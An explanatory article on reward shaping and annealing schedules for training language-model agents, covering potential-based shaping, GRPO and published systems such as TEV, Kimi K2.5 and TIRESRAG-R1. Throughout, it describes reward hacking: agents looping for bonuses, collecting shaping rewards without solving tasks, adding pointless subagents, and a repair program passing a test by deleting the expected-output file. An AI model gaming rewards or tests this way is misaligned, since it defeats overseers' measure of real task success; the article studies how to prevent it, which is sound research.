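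The designer can prevent this by keeping the total shaping reward for an attempt between 0 and 1, so that every success outscores every failure. But the agent learns to maximize its average reward, which can still be higher for an approach that always fails. If a difficult approach succeeds 30% of the time and earns no bonuses, its average reward is 0.3. A safe routine that never succeeds but always collects bonuses worth 0.5 earns more on average. The capped bonus in *FrameThinker* may have favored such a routine, since the model could collect it without working out the answer.

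Whether a bonus is too large depends on how much the task reward contributes to the update. In a GRPO group where every rollout fails, even a small shaping reward determines the whole update. This is especially risky when the shaping reward consists of penalties, because an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing. When Li and Shi trained agents on penalties without an outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap and warn that an agent can fall into it whenever most groups fail completely. Their remedy is to keep the outcome reward as the main incentive and to pair each penalty with a small reward for the correct action.

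The task reward can also outweigh a bonus. Modecrua and colleagues calculated one advantage for each turn's reward and another for the outcome, then added them. In failed attempts, a typical look-up received an advantage of about +0.05 from its bonus and about −0.87 from the outcome. Training therefore discouraged look-ups in those attempts, although the agent needed them and the designers had meant to encourage them. This effect appears only after GRPO has compared the rollouts in a group, so it can't be seen from the raw bonus of 0.3.

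### Outcome rewards have loopholes too

Training without process rewards can also lead to reward hacking. GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs software, once passed a test by deleting the file that held the expected output. An outcome reward also doesn't measure how the agent reaches the result. Li and Shi found that agents trained only on outcomes learned to solve simulated administration and customer-service tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt, for example by acting before checking a required condition.

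Dense penalties brought the agents' behaviour closer to what the designers wanted. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a real computer system, agents rewarded only for the outcome averaged 3.71 violations per attempt, while agents that also received penalties averaged 0.66. Their success rates were 12% and 10% respectively, a difference well within the variation between runs. Both groups failed at most tasks, so it is uncertain whether penalties would work as well for a highly capable agent.

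Density still adds to the risk. An outcome reward depends on one check at the end, while a dense reward may depend on dozens. If each of 50 checks has an independent 1% chance of rewarding a useless step, about 40% of attempts contain at least one such error. The agent also finds these errors sooner because the reward follows within a few actions, which speeds up learning of useless steps as much as useful ones. It can also collect dense rewards in attempts that fail, so training can reinforce an exploit long before the agent first succeeds.

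The size of this risk depends on the form of the reward. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) describes a group of search agents whose reward at each turn is the change in the answer's F1 score, a measure of its overlap with the correct answer. Replacing these rewards with a single reward for the final F1 score lowered performance by about 4 points on simple questions and about 15 on questions that require several searches. Because a turn that makes the answer worse receives a negative reward, the agents can't accumulate reward by repeatedly worsening and improving the answer. Under a similar rule, Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle would have lost on one half of each circle the reward it earned on the other. Potential-based shaping is the exact form of this idea.

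## Dense rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A *potential function*, Φ, gives each state a number meant to express how promising it is. For an agent repairing a database, Φ might be the fraction of tables that are already correct. Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for changes in this number. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

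where γ is the discount factor used in the return. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, a property known as policy invariance. The designer can choose almost any function for Φ, including a bad one. Ng and colleagues also traced some well-known faults in shaped rewards to bonuses that lacked this form.

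### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the attempt ends, the first term is zero, provided that Φ is zero in every state where an attempt can end. If the attempt never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from a given state therefore changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

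The argument applies from any state in an episode. The value of a state s and the value of each action in s both fall by Φ(s), so each action's advantage stays the same. An agent that already knew the true advantages would gain nothing from potential-based shaping, which can help only because a learning agent has to estimate them.

In the checkpoint example, a bonus of 0.3 for each arrival made endless looping the best policy when the shaping weight was above 0.63. To put the bonus into potential form, let Φ be 0.3 at the checkpoint and 0 everywhere else, with γ still at 0.9. Leaving the checkpoint now gives a shaping reward of −0.3, and returning to it gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The discounted total is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.27 = −0.057 for one lap and −0.057 / (1 − 0.81) = −0.3 for endless laps. An agent that walks to the goal also receives −0.3 on leaving the checkpoint, and no shaping reward after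 that. Looping and finishing therefore get the same total shaping reward, so finishing stays ahead by 0.9 at any shaping weight.

This potential is safe but gives little guidance, since the agent gets the same penalty for leaving the checkpoint in either direction. Suppose the designer also gives a potential of 0.6 to the state between the checkpoint and the goal. A step towards the goal now has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.24, while a step away still has one of −0.3, so the agent gets useful feedback straight away. The last step has a shaping reward of −0.6 along with the task reward of 1, so the discounted shaping total is 0.24 − 0.9 × 0.6 = −0.3, as before.

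### What the necessity half claims

Conversely, if F does not have the potential form, then there is some task with the same states and actions in which the best policy after adding F is suboptimal for the original goal. Ng and colleagues conclude that a designer who adds a reward of any other form has to know something more about the task to rule this out.

The converse therefore concerns guarantees that hold without knowledge of the task. Other dense rewards can still be harmless in a particular task. The original checkpoint bonus lacks the potential form, but at a weight of 0.3 it leaves the best policy unchanged because the task reward outweighs it. A designer who knows how a task works can safely use a wider range of rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the full set of reward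 changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. For example, when an action has several possible results, a designer can move reward from one result to another as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

### When the guarantee holds

The discount factor in F has to match the one in the return. If the designer of the checkpoint example rewards the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but keeps γ at 0.9 in the return, endless looping lowers the return by about 0.16w, while walking to the goal still lowers it by 0.3w. The best policy is then no longer guaranteed to stay the same, although the bias here is small and only a weight above 6 would change it.

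The proof also assumes that Φ and the shaping weight stay fixed, but annealing by definition changes the weight. Retrained scorers, such as the one in Online Process Reward Learning, also change during training. Boundedness matters only when an attempt can go on forever, and it holds automatically when the number of states is finite.

Designers of agents are most likely to break the condition on terminal states. Suppose the potential Φ is the fraction of a task that the agent has completed, currently 0.8, and there is no discounting. The agent can stop now and fail, or try a last step that completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise destroys all its work. The expected task reward is 0.3 for trying and 0 for stopping. If the potential drops to zero at the end of every attempt, shaping adds −0.8 to both choices, so trying is still better by 0.3.

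Now suppose the designer leaves the final potential in place and the weight is 1. Stopping gives a shaping reward of 0. Trying gives 1 + 0.2 with probability 0.3 and −0.8 with probability 0.7, an average of −0.2, so the best policy is now to stop with the job unfinished.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the condition also applies when a step limit cuts an attempt short. Intuitively, the potential added to the reward on one step is subtracted on the next, so if there is no next step, it has to be subtracted immediately. This matters for language-model agents, whose attempts often end because they reach a limit on turns or text length.

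### Shaping as a choice of starting values

In simple learning algorithms, potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent better initial guesses. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After receiving a reward r, it updates the relevant entry by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Consider two learners that go through the same experiences. One receives the shaping reward and starts with a table of zeros. The other receives only the task reward but starts with the value Φ(s) for every action in state s.

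On the first step, the shaped learner's bracket contains the task reward plus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The other learner's bracket contains the same three terms, because its initial guesses about the next and current states contribute γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s). The two tables change by the same amount, so they still differ by exactly Φ(s), and the same argument applies at every later step. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* and showed that the two learners also behave identically under a broad category of policies. These include any policy that chooses by comparing the values of actions in the same state, since adding Φ(s) to all of them doesn't change how they compare.

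The result explains why even a bad potential does no permanent damage in this setting, where experience eventually overwrites the starting values. It doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, which have no separate entry for each state. A designer can't just write Φ into the network, and an update for one state changes the estimates for others. Müller and Kudenko note that the equivalence also fails when the potential changes during training. Nor does it apply to GRPO, which keeps no value estimates to initialise.

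### Why learning can still be slow

If shaping amounts to giving the agent initial guesses, a misleading potential gives it wrong ones, which it has to unlearn. Suppose a potential overrates a dead-end state by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit corrects at most a tenth of the remaining error, so the agent needs at least 22 visits to bring the error below 0.1. In a region with a thousand such states, the agent could spend tens of thousands of steps before it stops favoring the region. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to learn that policy.

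The ideal choice for Φ is the value that the best policy would earn from each state, though even this potential can fail to help. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) shows that with this choice, the best action in every state has an average shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent can then recognise a mistake from its immediate reward alone.

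Müller and Kudenko gave this ideal potential to a Q-learning agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid. When the initial value estimates were all zero, the agent quickly found a good route. When they were all 1 or all −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, possibly several times. With estimates of −1, whatever the agent tries first turns out better than estimated, so it tends to stick with that action even if it is a poor one.

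Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for correct steps. If the potential Φ(s) rises by δ in one step, the shaping reward is positive only when δ is greater than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.95. Each correct step adds 0.025 to the potential, so the shaping reward is positive only while the potential is below 0.475. In the second half of the task, every correct step receives a negative shaping reward. Going backwards would give an even lower shaping reward, so the best policy is the same, but an agent whose value estimates start at zero will at first avoid steps it should repeat.

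Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state. In theory this doesn't change the best policy, but it shifts the reward for every step between non-terminal states by the same amount, and so affects which actions look better than the agent's initial estimates. With γ = 0.99, lowering all these potentials by 100 raises the reward for each such step by 1.

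They tested such shifts with a deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, over ten training runs per setting. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a car back and forth to get out of a valley and receives a reward of -1 on every step. The potential was the car's speed. The agent succeeded reliably only with the unshifted potential or a shift of +1 per step, which cancels the penalty, and the +1 shift gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below helped it learn faster than it did without shaping. Positive shifts kept its performance close to zero.

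A large shift can cause trouble at the end of an attempt, where the potential must return to zero. In a grid task with a penalty of 1 per step, the shift that best suited the ordinary steps made the potentials strongly negative, so the agent received a large bonus whenever an attempt ended, even if it ended because of the step limit. Some runs found the goal quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out. Other parts of modern training systems also complicate the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, treats the guarantee as conditional when shaping is combined with stored experience, learned value estimates and reward normalisation.

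### Progress rewards for language-model agents

Without discounting, exact potential-based shaping has no effect in GRPO. All the rollouts in a group start from the same state, so each receives the same shaping total, −Φ(s₀), which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Eight failed rollouts still tie, even if some made more progress than others.

Giving credit turn by turn does not fully solve this. The shaping rewards from one turn to the end of the attempt add up to the negative of the potential of the state in which that turn began. The agent's action at that turn cannot affect this sum, so on average the sum has no effect on the policy update. It can make the updates less noisy, as a good estimate of the state's value would. To rank failed attempts, a designer has to depart from the exact potential-based form.

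Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, do so deliberately. They trained language models on 1,170 long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a retail database from damaged files. For each task, a program first generates a complete and correct set of data, which stays hidden, and then damages a copy for the agent to repair. The training system can therefore compare the agent's files with the right answer after every turn. The potential is

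Φ(s) = Σ wᵥcᵥ(s)

where v runs over the milestones of the task, the weights wᵥ add up to 1, and cᵥ is the lowest score among a milestone and everything it depends on. If a sales table is half right, a faultless summary built on it gets at most half its credit. Before admitting a task to the training set, Hu and colleagues checked that 14 ways of gaming it, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, all left the potential at zero.

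Each turn earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, and a rollout that passes the final check earns a further 1. The total is 1.25 for a success and 0.25Φ(s_T) for a failure, because Hu and colleagues keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero. They state that this gives up policy invariance. As with a capped bonus, every success outscores every failure, but the average reward can still favour a less successful policy. This can happen only if the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. Suppose one policy succeeds 10% of the time and nearly finishes the rest, while another succeeds 25% of the time and makes no progress in the rest. Their average rewards are about 0.35 and 0.31, so training would favour the first.

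The benefit is that training can use groups in which every rollout fails. Hu and colleagues ran 24 groups of eight rollouts on versions of the database task. None of the 192 rollouts passed, so an outcome reward would have produced no update, but the rollouts' final potentials differed within every group.

They then compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model and testing it five times on each of 18 tasks from a separate benchmark. The benchmark's graders also give partial credit, and the second column shows the average partial-credit score.

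| Training reward | Average score | Attempts fully solved | Tasks solved at least once in five tries | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | – |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Change in potential, one baseline for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| Change in potential, separate baseline for each turn | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
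| Level of potential at each turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

The gain of 0.04 over the outcome reward is in partial credit. The difference in complete solutions is only one or two attempts out of 90, and the second-to-last column compares two tasks with one. Each reward also had only one random seed, so the evidence for better final performance is weak. The saving in computation is more convincing. Hu and colleagues discard tied groups and sample new ones, which probably explains why a step with the outcome reward took nearly twice as long.

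The table also gives little support for rewarding changes rather than levels, since both reached an average score of 0.29. But agents rewarded for the level earned credit again on every turn in a good state. They produced longer rollouts and more often reached the text limit before submitting, which is a milder version of the bicycle's circling.

### When a progress reward has something to measure

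A progress reward breaks ties only if it varies within the group, and Li and Shi found that in software repair it often does not. A natural measure of progress is the fraction of failing tests that the agent has fixed. In 48 repair tasks, two-thirds had only one failing test, so the fraction was the same as the outcome. On the remaining tasks, a model with 30 billion parameters fixed no tests in 156 rollouts, so the dense reward was always zero and could not have produced an update. A designer can check for this problem by running the untrained model a few times and seeing whether its progress scores vary.

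In theorem proving, scores did vary. Li and Shi gave credit for reducing the number of goals left to prove. With this credit, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 90% success in an average of 4.4 training iterations, compared with 7.0 for the outcome reward. A model with 30 billion parameters took 5.4 instead of 8.5. Training with the outcome reward broke down in one of five runs at the smaller size and three of five at the larger. With either reward, every run that didn't break down reached 100% success, so the credit made training faster and more reliable but didn't raise the final success rate.

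These repeated runs are more reliable than a single comparison. In an early pilot by Li and Shi, one run with the dense reward learned 2.4 times as fast, but the advantage reversed when they repeated the same set-up.

### Does a correct potential make annealing unnecessary?

There is a good case that the exact form needs no annealing schedule. Multiplying F by a fixed weight w gives another potential-based reward, with potential wΦ, so even a large weight leaves the best policy unchanged and a schedule has no distortion to remove. In tabular learning, the guidance also fades without a schedule as experience replaces the starting values.

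Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiment also supports leaving a well-aligned reward in place. They annealed the progress credit in three further runs of the smaller model, which took 5.3 iterations to reach 90% success instead of 4.4 and finished at 99% instead of 100%. Annealing brought no benefit and may have slowed learning slightly. However, the experiment does not test the theorem, because the training algorithm normalises the progress credit separately from the outcome, so the credit is not an exact potential.

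Annealing may still help because the theorem describes the best policy, while a real training run stops at whatever policy it has reached. A misleading potential can hold an agent back throughout a limited run, and lowering its weight might let the agent recover sooner. Designers also rarely use the exact form with language models, because GRPO cancels it. Once they keep the final potential, as Hu and colleagues do, the size of the weight matters again. Hu and colleagues held the weight at 0.25 in every run, so their results can't show whether annealing would have helped.

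Li and Shi did find a benefit from annealing in another experiment, where an agent had to complete a chain of file operations. The credit there rewarded good procedure, and when its weight stayed high, the agent took many unnecessary steps that complied with the procedure and succeeded less often at the final task.

The two experiments differ in whether the reward still varies among successful attempts. Every complete proof has no goals left, and every successful rollout in Hu and colleagues' system has a final potential of 1 and earns the same 1.25. As the agent improves, more of its groups consist entirely of successes, and within those groups the total reward is the same whatever weight the dense reward has. A bonus for procedure still varies among successful attempts, and it is the only thing left to optimise when a whole group succeeds, so annealing is most useful for rewards of this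 kind.

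## Schedules fixed in advance

A fixed schedule sets the shaping weight w from the training step alone, so the weight falls at the same steps whether the agent learns quickly, slowly or not at all. It is easy to implement and reproduce, but the designer has to guess before training starts when the agent will stop needing guidance.

A schedule fixed in advance specifies the starting weight, the shape and timing of the decline, and the final weight. The starting weight means little on its own, because a weight of 1 on a bonus of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.1 on a bonus of 1. The effect depends on the product of the weight and the bonus, relative to the task reward.

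### Shapes and timing

Let w₀ be the starting weight, t the current training step and T the total number of steps. A *linear* schedule lowers the weight by the same amount at every step:

w(t) = w₀(1 − t/T)

An *exponential* schedule halves the weight every h steps, so it falls fastest at the start and never quite reaches zero:

w(t) = w₀ × 2^(−t/h)

A *sigmoid* schedule follows an S-shaped curve with a midpoint c and a width s:

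w(t) = w₀ / (1 + exp((t − c)/s))

The weight is half of w₀ at step c and falls from 88% to 12% of w₀ between steps c − 2s and c + 2s. A *single switch* keeps the weight at w₀ until step c and then sets it to its final value, usually zero.

The table shows five schedules over a run of 200 steps, each starting at a weight of 1. The exponential schedule halves the weight every 40 steps, and both sigmoids have a width of 10.

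| Schedule | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | Step 180 | Step 200 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Sigmoid, midpoint 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid, midpoint 180 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Switch at step 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

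Three of these schedules have the same average weight but leave the agent different amounts of time to correct bad habits. In the checkpoint example, endless looping was the best policy until the weight fell below about 0.63. The exponential schedule reaches that weight at step 27, the linear one at step 74 and the earlier sigmoid at step 95. The later sigmoid reaches it at step 175, which leaves 25 steps to unlearn the looping that training has reinforced until then.

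Reducing the guidance too early causes the opposite problem. If the agent still succeeds in only 1% of rollouts when the guidance ends, about 92% of its groups of eight rollouts will again provide no signal.

The final weight also matters, because even a small one can still have a large effect under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. In groups where every rollout fails, this normalisation leaves the guidance nearly intact at step 200 of the exponential schedule in the table. To remove the guidance, the designer has to set the weight to exactly zero, discard groups with tied outcomes or use an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

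### Early schedules in competitive games

Fixed schedules predate language-model agents. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal and colleagues trained simulated bodies to compete at tasks such as sumo wrestling. A body that cannot stand up rarely wins, so they added a dense exploration reward for basic skills such as standing and walking. They then annealed this reward to zero early enough for the agents to spend most of training on the competition reward alone.

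Their formula lowers one reward while raising the other. With s for the exploration reward and R for the competition reward, the agent trains on

αs + (1 − α)R

where α falls linearly from 1 to 0. In the notation R + wF, this corresponds to a shaping weight of α/(1 − α), which is 9 when α is 0.9, 1 when α is 0.5 and 0.11 when α is 0.1. A straight line in α is therefore a very steep early drop in the relative weight of the guidance, followed by a gentle one.

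OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, used a scheduled weight for a different purpose. Berner and colleagues described it in 2019 in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Five agents played as a team, and each earned individual rewards for events such as collecting resources. A weight called team spirit, τ, set how much of these rewards the agents shared. Agent i received

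(1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where ρᵢ is its own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average. If one agent earns 1 and the other four earn nothing, that agent keeps the whole reward when τ is 0, and each agent gets 0.2 when τ is 1. Low values make it easier to tell which agent earned the reward, and high values encourage teamwork, so the developers raised τ over training.

The team's total reward is 1 in both cases, so changing τ removes no reward. The dense rewards were still in place at the end of training. OpenAI Five's success is therefore evidence that scheduling how agents share credit can be useful, but it provides little evidence about removing a bonus.

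### Kimi K2.5 and the bonus for delegating

A recent large-scale example does remove its bonuses. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes training a model to split a task among several subagents that work in parallel. Only the orchestrator, the agent that plans and delegates, learns. The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. If both learned at once, it would be unclear whether a wrong answer came from the plan or its execution.

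The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁r_parallel + λ₂r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, is the task reward for the quality of the final result. The term r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it according to the share of subtasks those subagents complete.

The bonus for creating subagents addresses *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide a task well may do better alone. If so, training on the task reward makes it delegate less, which leaves it fewer examples of delegation to learn from.

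Rewarding delegation creates the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which subagents have no useful work to do. The finish reward reduces this incentive because subagents do not complete impossible or incoherent assignments, but a pointless subtask can still be very easy to complete. The Kimi Team therefore annealed λ₁ and λ₂ to zero so that the final policy would optimise the task reward.

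An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose λ₁ starts at 0.3 and λ₂ at 0.2, and the orchestrator solves 60% of tasks alone but only 40% when it delegates badly. Delegating badly while collecting both bonuses in full initially earns an average reward of 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, against 0.6 for working alone. If both weights fall linearly to zero over 200 steps, the two approaches earn the same reward at step 120. A fixed schedule lowers the weights at the same rate whether or not the orchestrator has learned to delegate well by then. If it has learned to solve more than 60% of tasks by delegating, it will keep delegating without any bonus. If it still delegates badly, it will go back to working alone, and the bonuses will have achieved nothing.

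The technical report does not disclose the real schedule, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how developers train teams of agents. In its launch announcement, Kimi calls the method "staged reward shaping" and explains that it encourages parallelism early and gradually shifts towards task success, but gives no starting weights or curve. Zhang also found no theory of when or how fast such weights should fall. In the 84 works the survey covers, designers who combined several rewards had set the weights by hand.

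The trained system performed well. The table compares its scores with those of the same model working as a single agent.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, difficult web research | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, broad information gathering | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's internal benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the system also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast. These results support using subagents, but they do not show whether the schedule helped. Testing that would require training other orchestrators with constant bonuses or none. The benefit of subagents is also hard to isolate, because a single agent that could discard its old context when it ran out of room scored 74.9 on BrowseComp. Much of the 17.8-point gain may therefore come from giving each subagent a fresh context.

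Other parts of the training also encouraged delegation, and they did not fade. The Kimi Team limited each attempt by its *critical steps*, which count the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent at each stage. Three subagents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps add 30 to this total, not 52. The orchestrator can therefore save steps by splitting the longest job, but not by adding idle subagents. Many training tasks were also too large to finish one step at a time within the limit. The average number of subagents working in parallel rose throughout training, but this might have happened under many different schedules for the bonuses.

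Annealing is more effective here than in ordinary GRPO because the training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. When every rollout in a group gets the same task reward, halving λ₁ and λ₂ therefore halves the advantages that the bonuses produce. These groups then have less influence relative to groups in which the task reward varies.

Moonshot used another fixed schedule, called Toggle, to make its models' answers shorter. It alternates between a phase with no length budget and a phase in which a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds the budget. The budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough, so the schedule is partly adaptive. *Kimi K2.5* explains that models trained under a constant budget failed to use extra length when they later had it. With Toggle, an earlier Kimi model produced 25–30% fewer tokens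 with almost no loss of performance. Alternating can be an alternative to annealing when a reward conflicts with the main goal but remains useful.

### TIRESRAG-R1 and a late decline

The clearest published comparison of schedule shapes comes from a much smaller system. He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The questions require several linked facts, such as where the founder of a particular company was born. Their method, TIRESRAG-R1, adds three process rewards to the reward for the answer:

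R_total = R_answer + a(t) × (0.6R_thinking + 0.3R_sufficient + 0.3R_reflect)

The answer reward is the answer's F1 score, from 0 to 1. A separate language model gives the thinking reward, from 0 to 1, for sound reasoning that follows the evidence. It also gives the sufficiency reward, which is 1 if the agent found enough information to answer the question and 0 if it did not. The reflection reward applies when the agent revises its first answer. It is +1 for correcting a mistake, −1 for replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

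He and colleagues were concerned that the model would learn to collect the process rewards and neglect the answer. When the process rewards have full weight, a completely wrong answer can earn at most 0.9, so it always scores below a completely correct one. But an answer with an F1 score of 0.5 and perfect marks for thinking and evidence earns 1.4, while a correct answer with no marks for either earns only 1.

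The weight on the process rewards follows a sigmoid that drops near the end of training:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T)/10))

In a 200-step run, the weight on the process rewards is 0.88 at step 160, 0.5 at step 180 (the midpoint of the decay) and still 0.12 at step 200, so training ends before the process rewards disappear.

The final weight depends on the length of the run, because the midpoint scales with T but the width stays at 10 steps. After a run of 500 steps, the weight would be 0.007. After a run of 75 steps, roughly one pass through the 8,148 training questions in batches of 108, it would be 0.32. Using the same formula for a shorter run may therefore remove much less of the guidance than intended. Replacing the 10 with 0.02T would make the final weight 0.007 for any run length.

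(The pseudocode in the paper's appendix gives the exponent as (T − 0.9t)/10, which would make the weight rise from almost zero to 0.12 over 200 steps. This contradicts the paper's description of a weight that stays level and then drops sharply, so it is probably a misprint.)

In an appendix, He and colleagues compare this schedule with a constant weight, a linear decline and other variants on four test sets. The linear decline did worst, scoring 2.35 percentage points lower on average for exact matches with the correct answer. They suggest that it withdrew the process rewards too early. The late sigmoid came first or second on every test set, and the constant weight gave fairly stable but lower results.

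The winning sigmoid schedule is closer to a constant weight than to a linear decline. Its average weight over a run of 200 steps is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for the linear schedule, so the two differ in the total amount of guidance as well as its timing. A schedule that kept full weight until the last fifth of training and then declined linearly would have nearly the same average weight as the sigmoid, and might have done just as well. The result supports keeping useful guidance for longer, but it doesn't show that an S-shaped curve is better.

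The 2.35-point difference could also easily be due to chance. Three of the test sets contain 500 questions each and the fourth has 125, so the average score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, before counting any variation between training runs. Removing any one of the process rewards lowered the same measure by 5 to 8 points, so the choice of rewards seems to have mattered more than the schedule.

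TIRESRAG-R1 also discards questions that all the rollouts answer correctly or all answer wrongly. Without this filter, the process rewards would determine the whole update for such questions at almost any weight. When He and colleagues removed the filter, training collapsed, and the average F1 score fell about 21 points below ordinary GRPO's, which also had no filter. The effect of process rewards on these questions would explain why the full method needed the filter much more than GRPO did, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

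### A fading bonus and a fading penalty

Designers can also schedule a reward that applies only to successful attempts. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with groups of eight rollouts. For each problem, the model also made an attempt with a worked example from another problem in its prompt. If this guided attempt was correct, it replaced one of the eight ordinary ones. In one variant of their method, ICPO, a correct guided attempt also earned a bonus of 1 − t/T, so its total reward fell linearly from 2 to 1 over training.

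Only correct answers earn the bonus, so it cannot reward failure more than success. It can still discourage correct answers that the model found without help. The table applies the GRPO formula to two groups that each contain one correct guided attempt. In the mixed group, three of the other seven attempts are correct.

| Bonus | Mixed group: guided | Mixed group: other correct | Mixed group: wrong | All correct: guided | All correct: others |
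|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1.98 | +0.54 | −0.90 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0.5 | +1.61 | +0.75 | −0.96 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In the mixed group, the preference for the guided attempt fades as the bonus shrinks. When every attempt is correct, the preference does not fade, and the seven unaided correct answers keep a negative advantage, until the bonus reaches zero. Groups with all correct attempts become more common as the model improves.

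Huang and colleagues compared ICPO with and without the bonus on two sizes of the Qwen3 model. The bonus lowered average mathematics scores by 1.1 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one, but raised scores on other subjects by 2.6 and 1.0 points. These comparisons are between a fading bonus and no bonus, so they do not show whether the fading helped.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gradually removes an extra penalty instead. It trains search agents that periodically summarise their progress to save space and cite the earlier turns that mattered most. The training system compares these citations across rollouts of the same task. If agents cite similar turns, such as searches that return mostly the same documents, in at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones, the system treats those turns as repeated failures. It multiplies their negative advantages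 by a weight that falls linearly from 1.5 to 1.0 during training.

The weight has no effect at 1, rather than at 0, because it multiplies an advantage instead of adding a reward. At the start of training, it changes an advantage of −0.38 to −0.57, and by the end it leaves the advantage unchanged. The multiplication happens after GRPO has normalised the rewards, so normalisation cannot cancel the weight's decline the way it cancels the decline in ICPO's bonus.

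Yin and colleagues used a strong penalty early on to stop the agent from repeating unproductive searches, and a weaker one later to leave more room for exploration. On a web research benchmark, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 34.9% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 40.6% to 26.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Without it, the smaller model searched excessively and failed to commit to an answer. This ablation removed the penalty for all of training, so it doesn't show whether the schedule worked better than a constant weight of 1.5 would have.

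## Whether the original goal is restored when the weight reaches zero

The usual argument for annealing is that a distorted reward early in training does no lasting harm. It assumes that the agent trains on the task reward alone once the shaping weight is zero, that it can still leave whatever policy the guidance has led it to, and that enough training remains for it to do so. Each of these assumptions can fail.

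### What the agent optimises at zero weight

The first premise requires the weight to reach zero, but TIRESRAG-R1's late schedule, for example, still had a weight of 0.12 at the end of a 200-step run.

The training objective may also contain more than the reward. Some designers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. When the agent chooses between whole behaviours, the best policy under this objective gives behaviour x a probability proportional to

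π_ref(x) × exp(R(x)/β)

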